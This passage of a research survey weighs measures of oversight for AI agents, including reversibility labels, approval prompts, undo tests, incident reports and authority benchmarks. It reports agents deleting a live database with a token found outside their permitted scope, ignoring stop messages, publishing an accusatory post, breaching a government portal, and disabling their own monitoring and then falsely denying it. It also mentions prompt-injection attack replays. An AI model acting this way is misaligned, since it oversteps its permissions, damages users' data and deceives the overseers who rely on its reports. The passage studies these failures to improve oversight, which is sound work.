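The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the overall disagreement. Weighting each class by its real size raises agreement to about 74%. But R1 is the class that lets an agent make changes without asking, and the review upheld only one of the 31 R1 labels.

One coauthor did the review, guided by AI suggestions, so it can't establish which labels are correct. At least one suggestion was wrong because it didn't account for a browser search tool's ability to save results to a file. The reasons the review and the draft disagreed are more informative. They differed over whether outsiders might have seen a change, who would carry out the recovery, and whether to count things that could go wrong.

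People without a stake in the labels have also disagreed. In *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), 16 trained annotators judged recorded actions in phone apps. Pairs of annotators agreed on an action's reversibility 55.5% of the time, but on the severity of its impact 95% of the time. Part of the gap may be because annotators had five options for reversibility and three for impact. Language models of the time matched the annotators' final answers on reversibility in 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

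The optional hints that developers attach to MCP tools don't reliably show whether an action can be undone either. Waghmare and Sufi could translate the hints into classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of those the class differed from the draft label. Some differences were unavoidable because the hints can't express compensation. The differences matter most when they change whether the user is asked for approval. Under the hints, 20 tools would run without the approval that their draft labels require. Developers marked ten of these as read-only, but the registry classes them as irreversible. Another 41 tools would need approval that their draft labels don't require. Nobody has established whether the hints or the draft labels are more accurate.

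### Where the prompts would have appeared

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether using their classes would have put approval prompts in the right places. They took 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked out when each of several rules would have triggered a prompt. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible.

| When the rule asks | Attack actions with a prompt, out of 29 | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
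|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| By reversibility class, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| By reversibility class, treating some web visits as possible leaks | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule covered every attack action. It caught all eleven extra actions because, once the agent has read any data, it treats a visit to an unapproved web address as R4, since the address itself can carry the data out. Without that provision, five carefully defined classes did about as well as asking before every change.

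The last rule slightly increased the number of approval prompts, by nine overall. The increase came from 21 harmless runs in a simulated Slack workspace, where prompts rose from 34 to 47. Other office tasks had a few fewer prompts.

The agents weren't running during this test, so it can't show what would have happened after a refusal. It also counts a permission prompt as a success, even though a person might have clicked "yes", as most of Anthropic's testers did when they saw a dangerous command.

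### Four attempts to undo an action

A label such as R1 depends on an undo procedure, and Waghmare and Sufi tried several of these procedures to see if they worked.

The researchers first tested a text file in which an agent edited one paragraph and a colleague later edited another. They then tried to remove only the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the file brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

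The second experiment used Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. The registry listed saving a version, called a commit, as R1 because a documented command undoes it. The command worked for an ordinary commit. It failed when the commit completed a merge, which combines two lines of work, because it restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had made a later commit, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and kept the agent's.

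The third experiment used SQLite, a common database program. An agent created a table, and the researchers then deleted it. This normally restored the database, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite kept an empty internal table. That trace does little harm, but it is why the registry lists creating a table as R2 instead of R1. Deletion did more harm when someone had already added a row to the new table, because the row was lost even though the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

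Finally, they closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. An agent closing the tab would make the same call each time, and nothing in that call shows which browser or editor is involved.

These tests show that one label per tool isn't enough. To classify the Git commit correctly, someone would need to know whether a merge was in progress and whether a colleague was about to commit something else. The tests were small and used hand-picked cases, most with only two text samples, so they don't show how often an undo fails in ordinary work.

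### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements that an action must meet to count as restorable:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details, and a log shows the old account number. The log meets the first requirement. The second is not met if only the finance department can edit bank details, and the third is not met if the company has already paid the new account.

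A company can check the first two requirements before the agent acts by confirming that a complete copy exists and that the right person can restore it. The third requirement and the survival of the colleague's paragraph depend on what happens afterwards, and both become harder to guarantee the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. This is why the recovery condition includes the detection delay. None of the three requirements covers the paragraph's survival, which Waghmare and Sufi treat as a separate condition.

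### Why researchers label an email differently

Researchers disagree about how to classify even common actions, such as sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly counts a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi, however, class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4.

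Whether a sent email can be undone depends on its content. If an agent sends a customer the wrong meeting time, a correction an hour later probably fixes the problem, because the harm comes from the customer's mistaken belief. If it sends the customer another client's contract, no correction or backup can remove what the customer has learned. The agent uses the same tool in both cases, so a reversibility label for that tool that ignores the content will be too strict for the first email or too lenient for the second.

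Deleting a message can limit a leak without undoing it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general Slack channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent's response is probably the best available: it deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned.

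Side effects make it harder to classify an action as reversible or irreversible. Cancelling an order, for instance, may automatically send a confirmation email. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications like this and judge only the change itself. If every notification counted, much ordinary office work would be classed as irreversible, but ignoring them all would miss the occasional one that reveals something confidential.

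### Harm from several acceptable steps

*AgentHazard* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use computers, uses sequences of actions that are acceptable individually but harmful together. For example, an agent might read a salary file and then open a web page whose address contains the salaries. Each action is R0 on its own, but together they leak the salaries. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) concludes that judging each step in isolation isn't enough.

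A sequence of steps can be irreversible even if each step can be undone when taken alone, because an earlier step can change what a later one does. Undoing the steps in reverse order works only if each step can still be undone after the ones before it have run. Opening the web page can reveal salaries if the agent has read the salary file but reveals nothing otherwise, so no single reversibility class for the page visit is right in every run. Scoring a sequence by its weakest step, as Kang and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem when each step has been scored in isolation.

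The web rule in the replay handles one such combination by tracking whether the agent has read any data. *JANUS* (2026) instead trains a model on simulated runs to forecast the later consequences of an unfinished run, so that it can block a step before the harm occurs. A forecast could catch combinations that nobody wrote a rule for. However, the agent's owner can read a rule in advance to see what it covers, which is much harder with a trained model.

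Small changes can also add up without interacting. Suppose an agent rewrites 5,000 product descriptions over a month and gets a detail wrong in 100 of them. Staff can restore any one description in seconds, so each edit counts as R1. But to find the mistakes, someone has to check all 5,000. At two minutes each, this takes about 167 hours and costs €5,000 at €30 an hour, or €50 per mistake. If each mistake costs the company only €20 in complaints and refunds, leaving all 100 in place makes sense. Restoring everything from a backup would be faster, but it would discard 4,900 good descriptions.

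Zhai and colleagues count an action as irreversible if undoing it would be prohibitively costly. The month's work is irreversible by that standard, even though each edit can be undone on its own. A cumulative budget like the one proposed for military agents could force a review after every few hundred edits, but only if each reversible edit used up some of it.

### Searching for an undo before each action

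Software can look for a way to undo an action just before the agent takes it, instead of relying on a fixed label for each tool. POLAR, the gate that Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, does this using relations that a person has written. For example, the person might specify that cancelling a booking partly compensates for making it, with the loss of a fee, or that a certain change can be undone only while some condition holds. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR checks these relations against the current database and blocks the change unless it can assemble a sequence of undo steps with a high enough score.

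In the airline tasks, average task scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two strongest. In the retail tasks, scores fell for five of the six models. POLAR treated returns and exchanges of delivered goods as irreversible effects on the outside world, so it often blocked them. Customers request them often, and blocking them is a plausible reason for the lower retail scores.

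A further test makes it doubtful that POLAR's analysis of reversibility produced the gains. Kang and colleagues restricted the analysis to exact inverses. The airline relations didn't include any, so the system blocked nearly every change to a booking. With this restriction, the score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full system. The difference is well within the margin of error, which suggests that a weak agent may benefit just as much from a rule against changing almost anything.

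POLAR also never carried out the undo sequences it found. When it approves an action, an undo sequence exists according to the handwritten relations. The Git experiment shows how a documented undo can fail in a situation its description leaves out.

### How well agents recover

Li and colleagues studied agents' attempts to repair harm themselves. They collected 1,130 judgments in which people compared two recovery plans for the same accident, such as a computer infected by a malicious update. People generally preferred quick, targeted plans to thorough ones that also addressed long-term problems. But when two people compared the same pair of plans, their agreement score was only 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

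This makes R2 harder to assign in advance, because R2 depends on people accepting the result of the compensation. One manager might be satisfied once an infected computer is offline, while another wants it wiped. But the evidence is indirect, because two people can disagree about which plan is better and still find both acceptable.

The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. For each task, one model proposed ten plans and a second model, trained on the human judgments, chose one for the agent to carry out. The researchers estimate that people would prefer the result to that of the same agent without this help 67% of the time. That is a useful improvement, but the estimate doesn't measure how often either agent fully repaired the harm. Every task also begins after the harm has been detected, so the results don't measure detection, which may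 be the hardest part.

Recovery also becomes difficult when an agent can't tell whether its action worked. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error, tries again and charges the customer twice. Waghmare and Sufi's classes don't cover this case because they describe only what a call does when it succeeds as requested.

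In tests, agents using two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could otherwise complete, they succeeded 46.7% of the time when a confirmation went missing. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, succeeded only 21.5% of the time when they simply retried.

Recovery depended heavily on when the connection failed. The commercial models recovered in about 78% of cases when it failed before anything had changed. When the failure interrupted a change halfway, as in a partly finished database update, they never recovered by retrying, and they recovered in 26% of cases when they checked the state of the system first. An inspector who labels the tool in advance can't know when a connection will fail.

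Researchers have paid relatively little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any kind of rollback, the rarest of the ten capabilities the survey looked for. Those 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer can reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The count covers research papers, not commercial products, many of which have long had undo buttons and backups.

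### Making the label true by design

Defenders of reversibility labels can answer much of this by pointing out that a company can make an action reversible beforehand instead of predicting whether it can be undone. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an unfamiliar call counts as R4 until someone shows otherwise, but a file edit can count as R1 if the system has first saved a copy and confirmed it exists. In their file experiment, the system withheld the edit every time it couldn't make a copy. A file system that holds an agent's changes until a person accepts them applies the same idea to a whole task.

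Cautious defaults will hold up some work that customers or staff asked for, as POLAR did in the retail tasks. Of the 203 tools in the registry that aren't R0, 115 are R4, so a company that followed the suggested policy would require explicit authorization for its agents to use more than half of them.

Saved copies did little to reduce the number of approval prompts in the replay. The recordings contained 59 additions to files, of which 15 met the conditions for a private saved copy. All 15 files could be restored exactly in simulation, so the agent no longer needed approval for those edits. But 14 of the edits were in runs that included an attack, and the number of prompts in harmless runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,903. Saved copies would probably remove more prompts for an agent that mostly edits files, since more than half of these recordings were of simulated customer service.

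Copies are more useful where software can save everything that matters. In the Git experiment, restoring the files wasn't enough, because nobody had arranged to restore the merge markers too. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves the agent's whole environment before each step. When a run goes wrong, the method returns to an earlier step and keeps notes on what failed. This raised average success on long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points. The method relies on a model to detect the failure and choose how far back to go.

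The strongest support for the defenders comes from Sah and colleagues. They had agents attach an identifying code to each request so that a server could ignore a repeated request. Only three of the twelve test tasks used a service that checked the codes, and the two commercial models recovered from missing confirmations 33% of the time. When the researchers made every service check the codes, recovery rose to 97% and no action happened twice. Because the models were the same, the improvement came entirely from the services. This supports Zhai and colleagues' argument that only better tools, not a better model, can make an action easier to undo.

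An agent's owner often doesn't control the tools the agent uses. Sah and colleagues left methods based on saved copies out of their main comparison, partly because an agent can't save and restore the state of someone else's cloud or payment service. Before connecting an agent to a payment provider, a company can still find out whether the provider ignores duplicate requests and how long it allows for refunds.

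## What recorded incidents show about each measure

The experiments on reviewers and undo procedures used mistakes that researchers had chosen beforehand. Incident reports describe mistakes that agents made in ordinary use, and often include what the agent could access, who was watching, and whether anyone repaired the damage. However, they cover only failures that someone noticed and reported.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

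In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for running an agent without approval prompts. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and involve 13 products. Users filed 205 as issues on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

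They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone had demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. The figures on harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each figure leaves out reports that lacked the relevant detail:

| Question | Share of reports with a known answer |
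|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or changed files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach beyond the project? | Yes, in 42% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could people repair it? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully 40% |

In the remaining 40% of incidents, the user lost everything affected (23%) or part of it (17%), such as work they hadn't yet saved to the project's version history.

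These figures are evidence against relying on unattended time. If the 83% for noticing harm immediately and the 40% for being unable to repair it fully described the same reports, at least 23% of users would have noticed the harm immediately but been unable to repair it fully (83 + 40 − 100 = 23). This is only a rough guide, because the two percentages leave out different reports. The 83% is also probably too high for agents in general, because users who never notice harm don't report it. Security researchers reported the cases in which the user stayed unaware.

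The 42% matters for measuring action space. These agents normally have all the permissions of the user who started them, even if a programmer thinks of them as working in one project folder. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home folder, which that symbol also stands for. In 77 of the 290 reports, the agent could get around a rule against a particular tool by using the shell, for example by reading a forbidden file with a different command.

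User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. A company that tracked approval prompts would have had some warning when actions ran without approval, but when the prompt was unclear, its log would have recorded that a person reviewed the action.

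### A file system that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a file system that sits between an agent and the user's disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original intact until the user accepts the change. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can restore an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the user must approve before the agent opens files outside the project. The agent can't accept its own changes or approve its own requests.

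The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to tidy the code's layout also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For instance, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source code and treated that as normal. The originals were still safe, so a user could have rejected the changes.

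Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked permission in all 11, but its prompts showed the command and not the damage it would do.

No person reviewed the changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would have caught the remaining three cases. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easier to spot.

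On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 approvals per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often either way. Codex also averaged 0.4. A test program answered every prompt with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

Here the agent asked less often because people could undo more of its work. A company that counted only prompts would have recorded weaker oversight just as it made file damage easier to repair.

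YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer. It can't protect against the effects of a request that an agent sends to another company's server, and PocketOS lost its database through such a request.

### Whether PocketOS got its data back

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder described the incident in a post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

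The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed to match. It searched for another access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions.

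More than 30 hours later, the newest backup Crane could use was three months old, and Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Railway used backups that it keeps elsewhere in case of a disaster, such as the loss of a data center. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's behalf, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS had "all their data".

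PocketOS should therefore count as a temporary loss. It was still an oversight failure, because the bookings came back too late for Saturday's customers.

The case also shows that it can be hard to know in advance whether an action can be undone. A user who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but one made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through that interface on April 13, and a Railway employee called such deletions permanent in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. Less than two weeks later, Railway recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion.

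A later customer, docrocket-mad, accidentally deleted a database and was first told that Railway could do nothing without the customer's own backups. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad cited PocketOS and asked for the request to go to Railway's engineers. Crane's post had received more than 6.8 million views, so PocketOS may have got the chief executive's attention more easily than most customers would. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API.

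### Four other incidents

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction in the process.

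Willison describes screenshots in which Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then tells it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept deleting, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

Only that last act was an intervention, because the four messages didn't change what the agent did. A log that counted messages would have recorded four interventions in about three minutes and made the agent look closely supervised. One of the visible commands moved old email to the trash, where people can usually recover it. Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, and much of the damage may have been reversible, but she couldn't stop the agent from where she was.

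In the second incident, an agent built on OpenClaw proposed a change to a software project. The project's maintainer rejected the change because an AI had written it. Wang and colleagues report that the agent then looked up information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The agent's owner could delete the post, but that would not undo its effect on people who had already read it.

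*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files. The agent had been working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). The government announced the breach in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). He also told OpenAI's chief executive that he was disappointed by the company's slow disclosure (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Hollingworth, 2026).

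In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

The broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion of the finished edit of a season of the Swedish television series *The Challenge Sverige* and found that a person had deleted it, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The case therefore doesn't belong with these incidents, although the story was widely reported after the newspaper *Aftonbladet* blamed an AI agent in October 2026. The deletion happened weeks before the premiere, and a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but its launch moved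 to 2027.

### What each measure would have shown beforehand

Suppose an inspector had assessed each agent the day before its incident. This is what each measure would probably have shown:

| Incident | Intervention rate | Unattended time | Action space | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | No clear warning: the task was routine | No warning: the harm took nine seconds | Warning, if the inspector found the token | Warning from the programming interface, none from the website |
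| Yue's inbox | False reassurance: weeks of good work on a test inbox | No warning: Yue was watching | Warning: access to the whole inbox | Little warning: email went to the trash |
| Post about the maintainer | Not known | Not known | Warning: it could publish online | Warning: people can't unread a post |
| Medicare portal | Not known | Not known | Partial warning: it had internet access, but nobody had given it these files | Little warning: research is mostly reading |
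| Weakened monitoring | Not known | Not known | Warning: it could change the monitoring | No warning: people can restore a setting |

Action space does best in this table, partly because an agent can't act outside its action space, so every incident involves an agent that had enough access to cause it. The table leaves out agents that had the same access and did no harm. A rule that flagged every agent with a shell and an internet connection would also have flagged many harmless coding agents.

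Hindsight also makes the measure look better. An inspector who already knows about the PocketOS token can find it easily, but Crane, who had created it, didn't know what it could do. Users also can't rely on the AI system to tell them what it can do. In another case from Wang and colleagues, Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's.

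The PocketOS and Yue inbox incidents are both evidence against unattended time as a measure. Checking on the PocketOS agent every minute wouldn't have saved the database, and Yue was already watching her agent. The total length of a run still matters, whether or not someone is watching, because an agent may lose track of its instructions during a long run. Yue's instruction disappeared when the software condensed the conversation, and Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in 28 of their reports. OpenAI likewise found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behavior in line for longer.

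The weakened monitoring is the clearest case against using reversibility as the measure. The change would rate as minor because people could restore the earlier setting, even though it could keep them from noticing more serious changes. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues' reports describe agents that changed an editor's security settings. In another of the reports, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

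### Why incident reports can't rank the measures

Incident reports describe sessions that went wrong. To find out whether a feature predicts harm, a researcher also needs to know how common it is in sessions that went well.

Letting actions run without approval contributed to 80 of the 290 file reports, or 28%. Anthropic found that users bypassed permission prompts in about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. If the two groups were comparable, these similar rates would suggest that skipping approval hardly increases the risk, but they aren't comparable. The reports cover 13 products and mostly an earlier period, and people may skip approval mainly for long tasks or in test environments where mistakes don't matter. Skipping approval could therefore increase the risk a lot or a little, or even reduce it.

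Wang and colleagues counted 81 incidents involving a loss of control. In 45 of them, all at lower levels of autonomy, control failed within the interaction. The other 36 involved agents that kept working without input at every step, which gave users fewer chances to step in. The counts don't show that less autonomous agents are more dangerous, since people may use them far more often.

Incident reports also make irreversible actions look more common among failures than they are. Someone who restores a deleted file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, while someone who loses years of photos may warn everyone they know. The press has a similar bias. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes, but an agent that numbered the pages correctly would not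 have made the news.

Harm that people don't notice, or that a company keeps to itself, may never appear in incident records. In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers had to reconstruct deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). If cases like this mostly stay hidden, incident records will understate how much detection delay matters.

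The TV4 story shows that some reports are also wrong about whether an agent was involved. Anthropic's comparison of manually approved and automatically checked sessions does not rely on voluntary reports, but it covers only sessions that the company's systems flagged.

### Why 40% and 0.8% don't give a relative risk

In 40% of file incidents with a known outcome, people couldn't fully repair the damage. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls to be irreversible. Dividing one figure by the other doesn't show that irreversible actions are 50 times as dangerous, because the first is a share of incidents and the second is a share of tool calls.

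That isn't the right formula, even with perfect data. A relative risk compares two rates of harm:

**relative risk = (harms from irreversible actions ÷ irreversible actions) ÷ (harms from other actions ÷ other actions)**

Suppose agents take a million actions, 8,000 of them irreversible, and cause 100 harms, 40 of them through irreversible actions. The risk of harm is 40 in 8,000 for irreversible actions and 60 in 992,000 for the rest, so it is about 83 times as high for irreversible actions.

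But this assumes that people report every harm, or at least report both kinds equally often. If the 100 harms are only the reported ones, the answer depends on how many others there were:

| Share of harms that people report | Actual harms from irreversible actions | Actual harms from other actions | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of both kinds | 40 | 60 | 83 |
| 10% from irreversible actions, 1% from others | 400 | 6,000 | 8.3 |
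| 83% from irreversible actions, 1% from others | 48 | 6,000 | 1 |

In all three rows, 40% of the reported harms come from irreversible actions, but in the last row an irreversible action is no more likely to cause harm than a reversible one. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality.

The two percentages also measure different things. Zhong and colleagues recorded whether people could repair the damage afterward, while Claude judged from the tool call alone whether it appeared irreversible. Overwriting a file may appear reversible, but the loss is permanent if nobody has a copy. Conversely, the PocketOS deletion was supposed to be permanent, but the data was recovered.

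The percentages also describe different agents. The incident reports come mainly from people using coding agents on their own computers, while the 0.8% comes from businesses using Anthropic's models for many kinds of work. Even if everyone reported every incident, combining the two figures wouldn't give a meaningful relative risk.

### Studies that count every run

A benchmark avoids the problem of missing sessions because researchers record every run, whether or not it goes well. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina published a benchmark on agents that exceed their authority, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*.

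One study turned 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions into 286 simulated tasks. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent exceeds its authority if it posts to the forum from the user's account. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. Another AI model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with 97 of its judgments about authority.

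Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, although all of them had the same tasks and business tools. As in Yang and colleagues' tests, knowing which tools an agent had wouldn't have been enough to predict how often it would misuse them.

The study also provides some support for measuring human involvement. Agents could ask a simulated user a question at any time:

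| | Share of runs | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the user before finishing the task | 31.8% | 14.0% |
| Did not | 68.2% | 21.6% |

The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But this may not mean that asking prevented the mistakes, since agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user was also always available, never grew tired and refused every proposal that exceeded the agent's authority. Real people are less reliable, as Yan's experiment showed.

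Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressures that tempt agents to overstep. They go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them, because the rate in everyday use could be much lower. An agent can also exceed its authority without oversight failing. More than a third of the violations came from tasks in which overstepping did no direct harm, and the researchers didn't test whether a user would have noticed and repaired the rest.

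Agents also weren't clearly more careful when more was at stake. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in whether overstepping would cause direct harm, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs where it would cause harm and 20.8% of runs where it wouldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The severity of a mistake is therefore a poor predictor of how likely an agent is to make it.

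*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients, for example by arranging appointments. Among runs that achieved everything the patient needed, those in which the agent broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those in which it didn't. This doesn't show that length itself is the cause, because longer runs give an agent more opportunities to break a rule, and harder tasks may both take longer and give the agent more reason to break one.

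The timing of the violations also makes a simple limit on run length less attractive. The first violation typically came 42% of the way through a run, or around step 34 of an 80-step run. In 35% of the runs with a violation, the first came in the first third. A limit of 56 steps would have come too late for many of these violations and cut off many runs that followed the rules.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) examined 6,246 runs in which agents working for a company had to find out whether they were allowed to take an action. Agents almost always read something before acting, but many acted before they had read enough. In 32.8% of the runs where the action turned out to be forbidden, they had already done harm without enough evidence. GPT-6 Astra did this in 7.2% of such runs.

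Two other models often opened protected information before or while looking up the rules, and all of their violations were unauthorized reads. The usual reversibility classes treat reading as harmless, so a company that required approval only for irreversible changes would have let all of them through.
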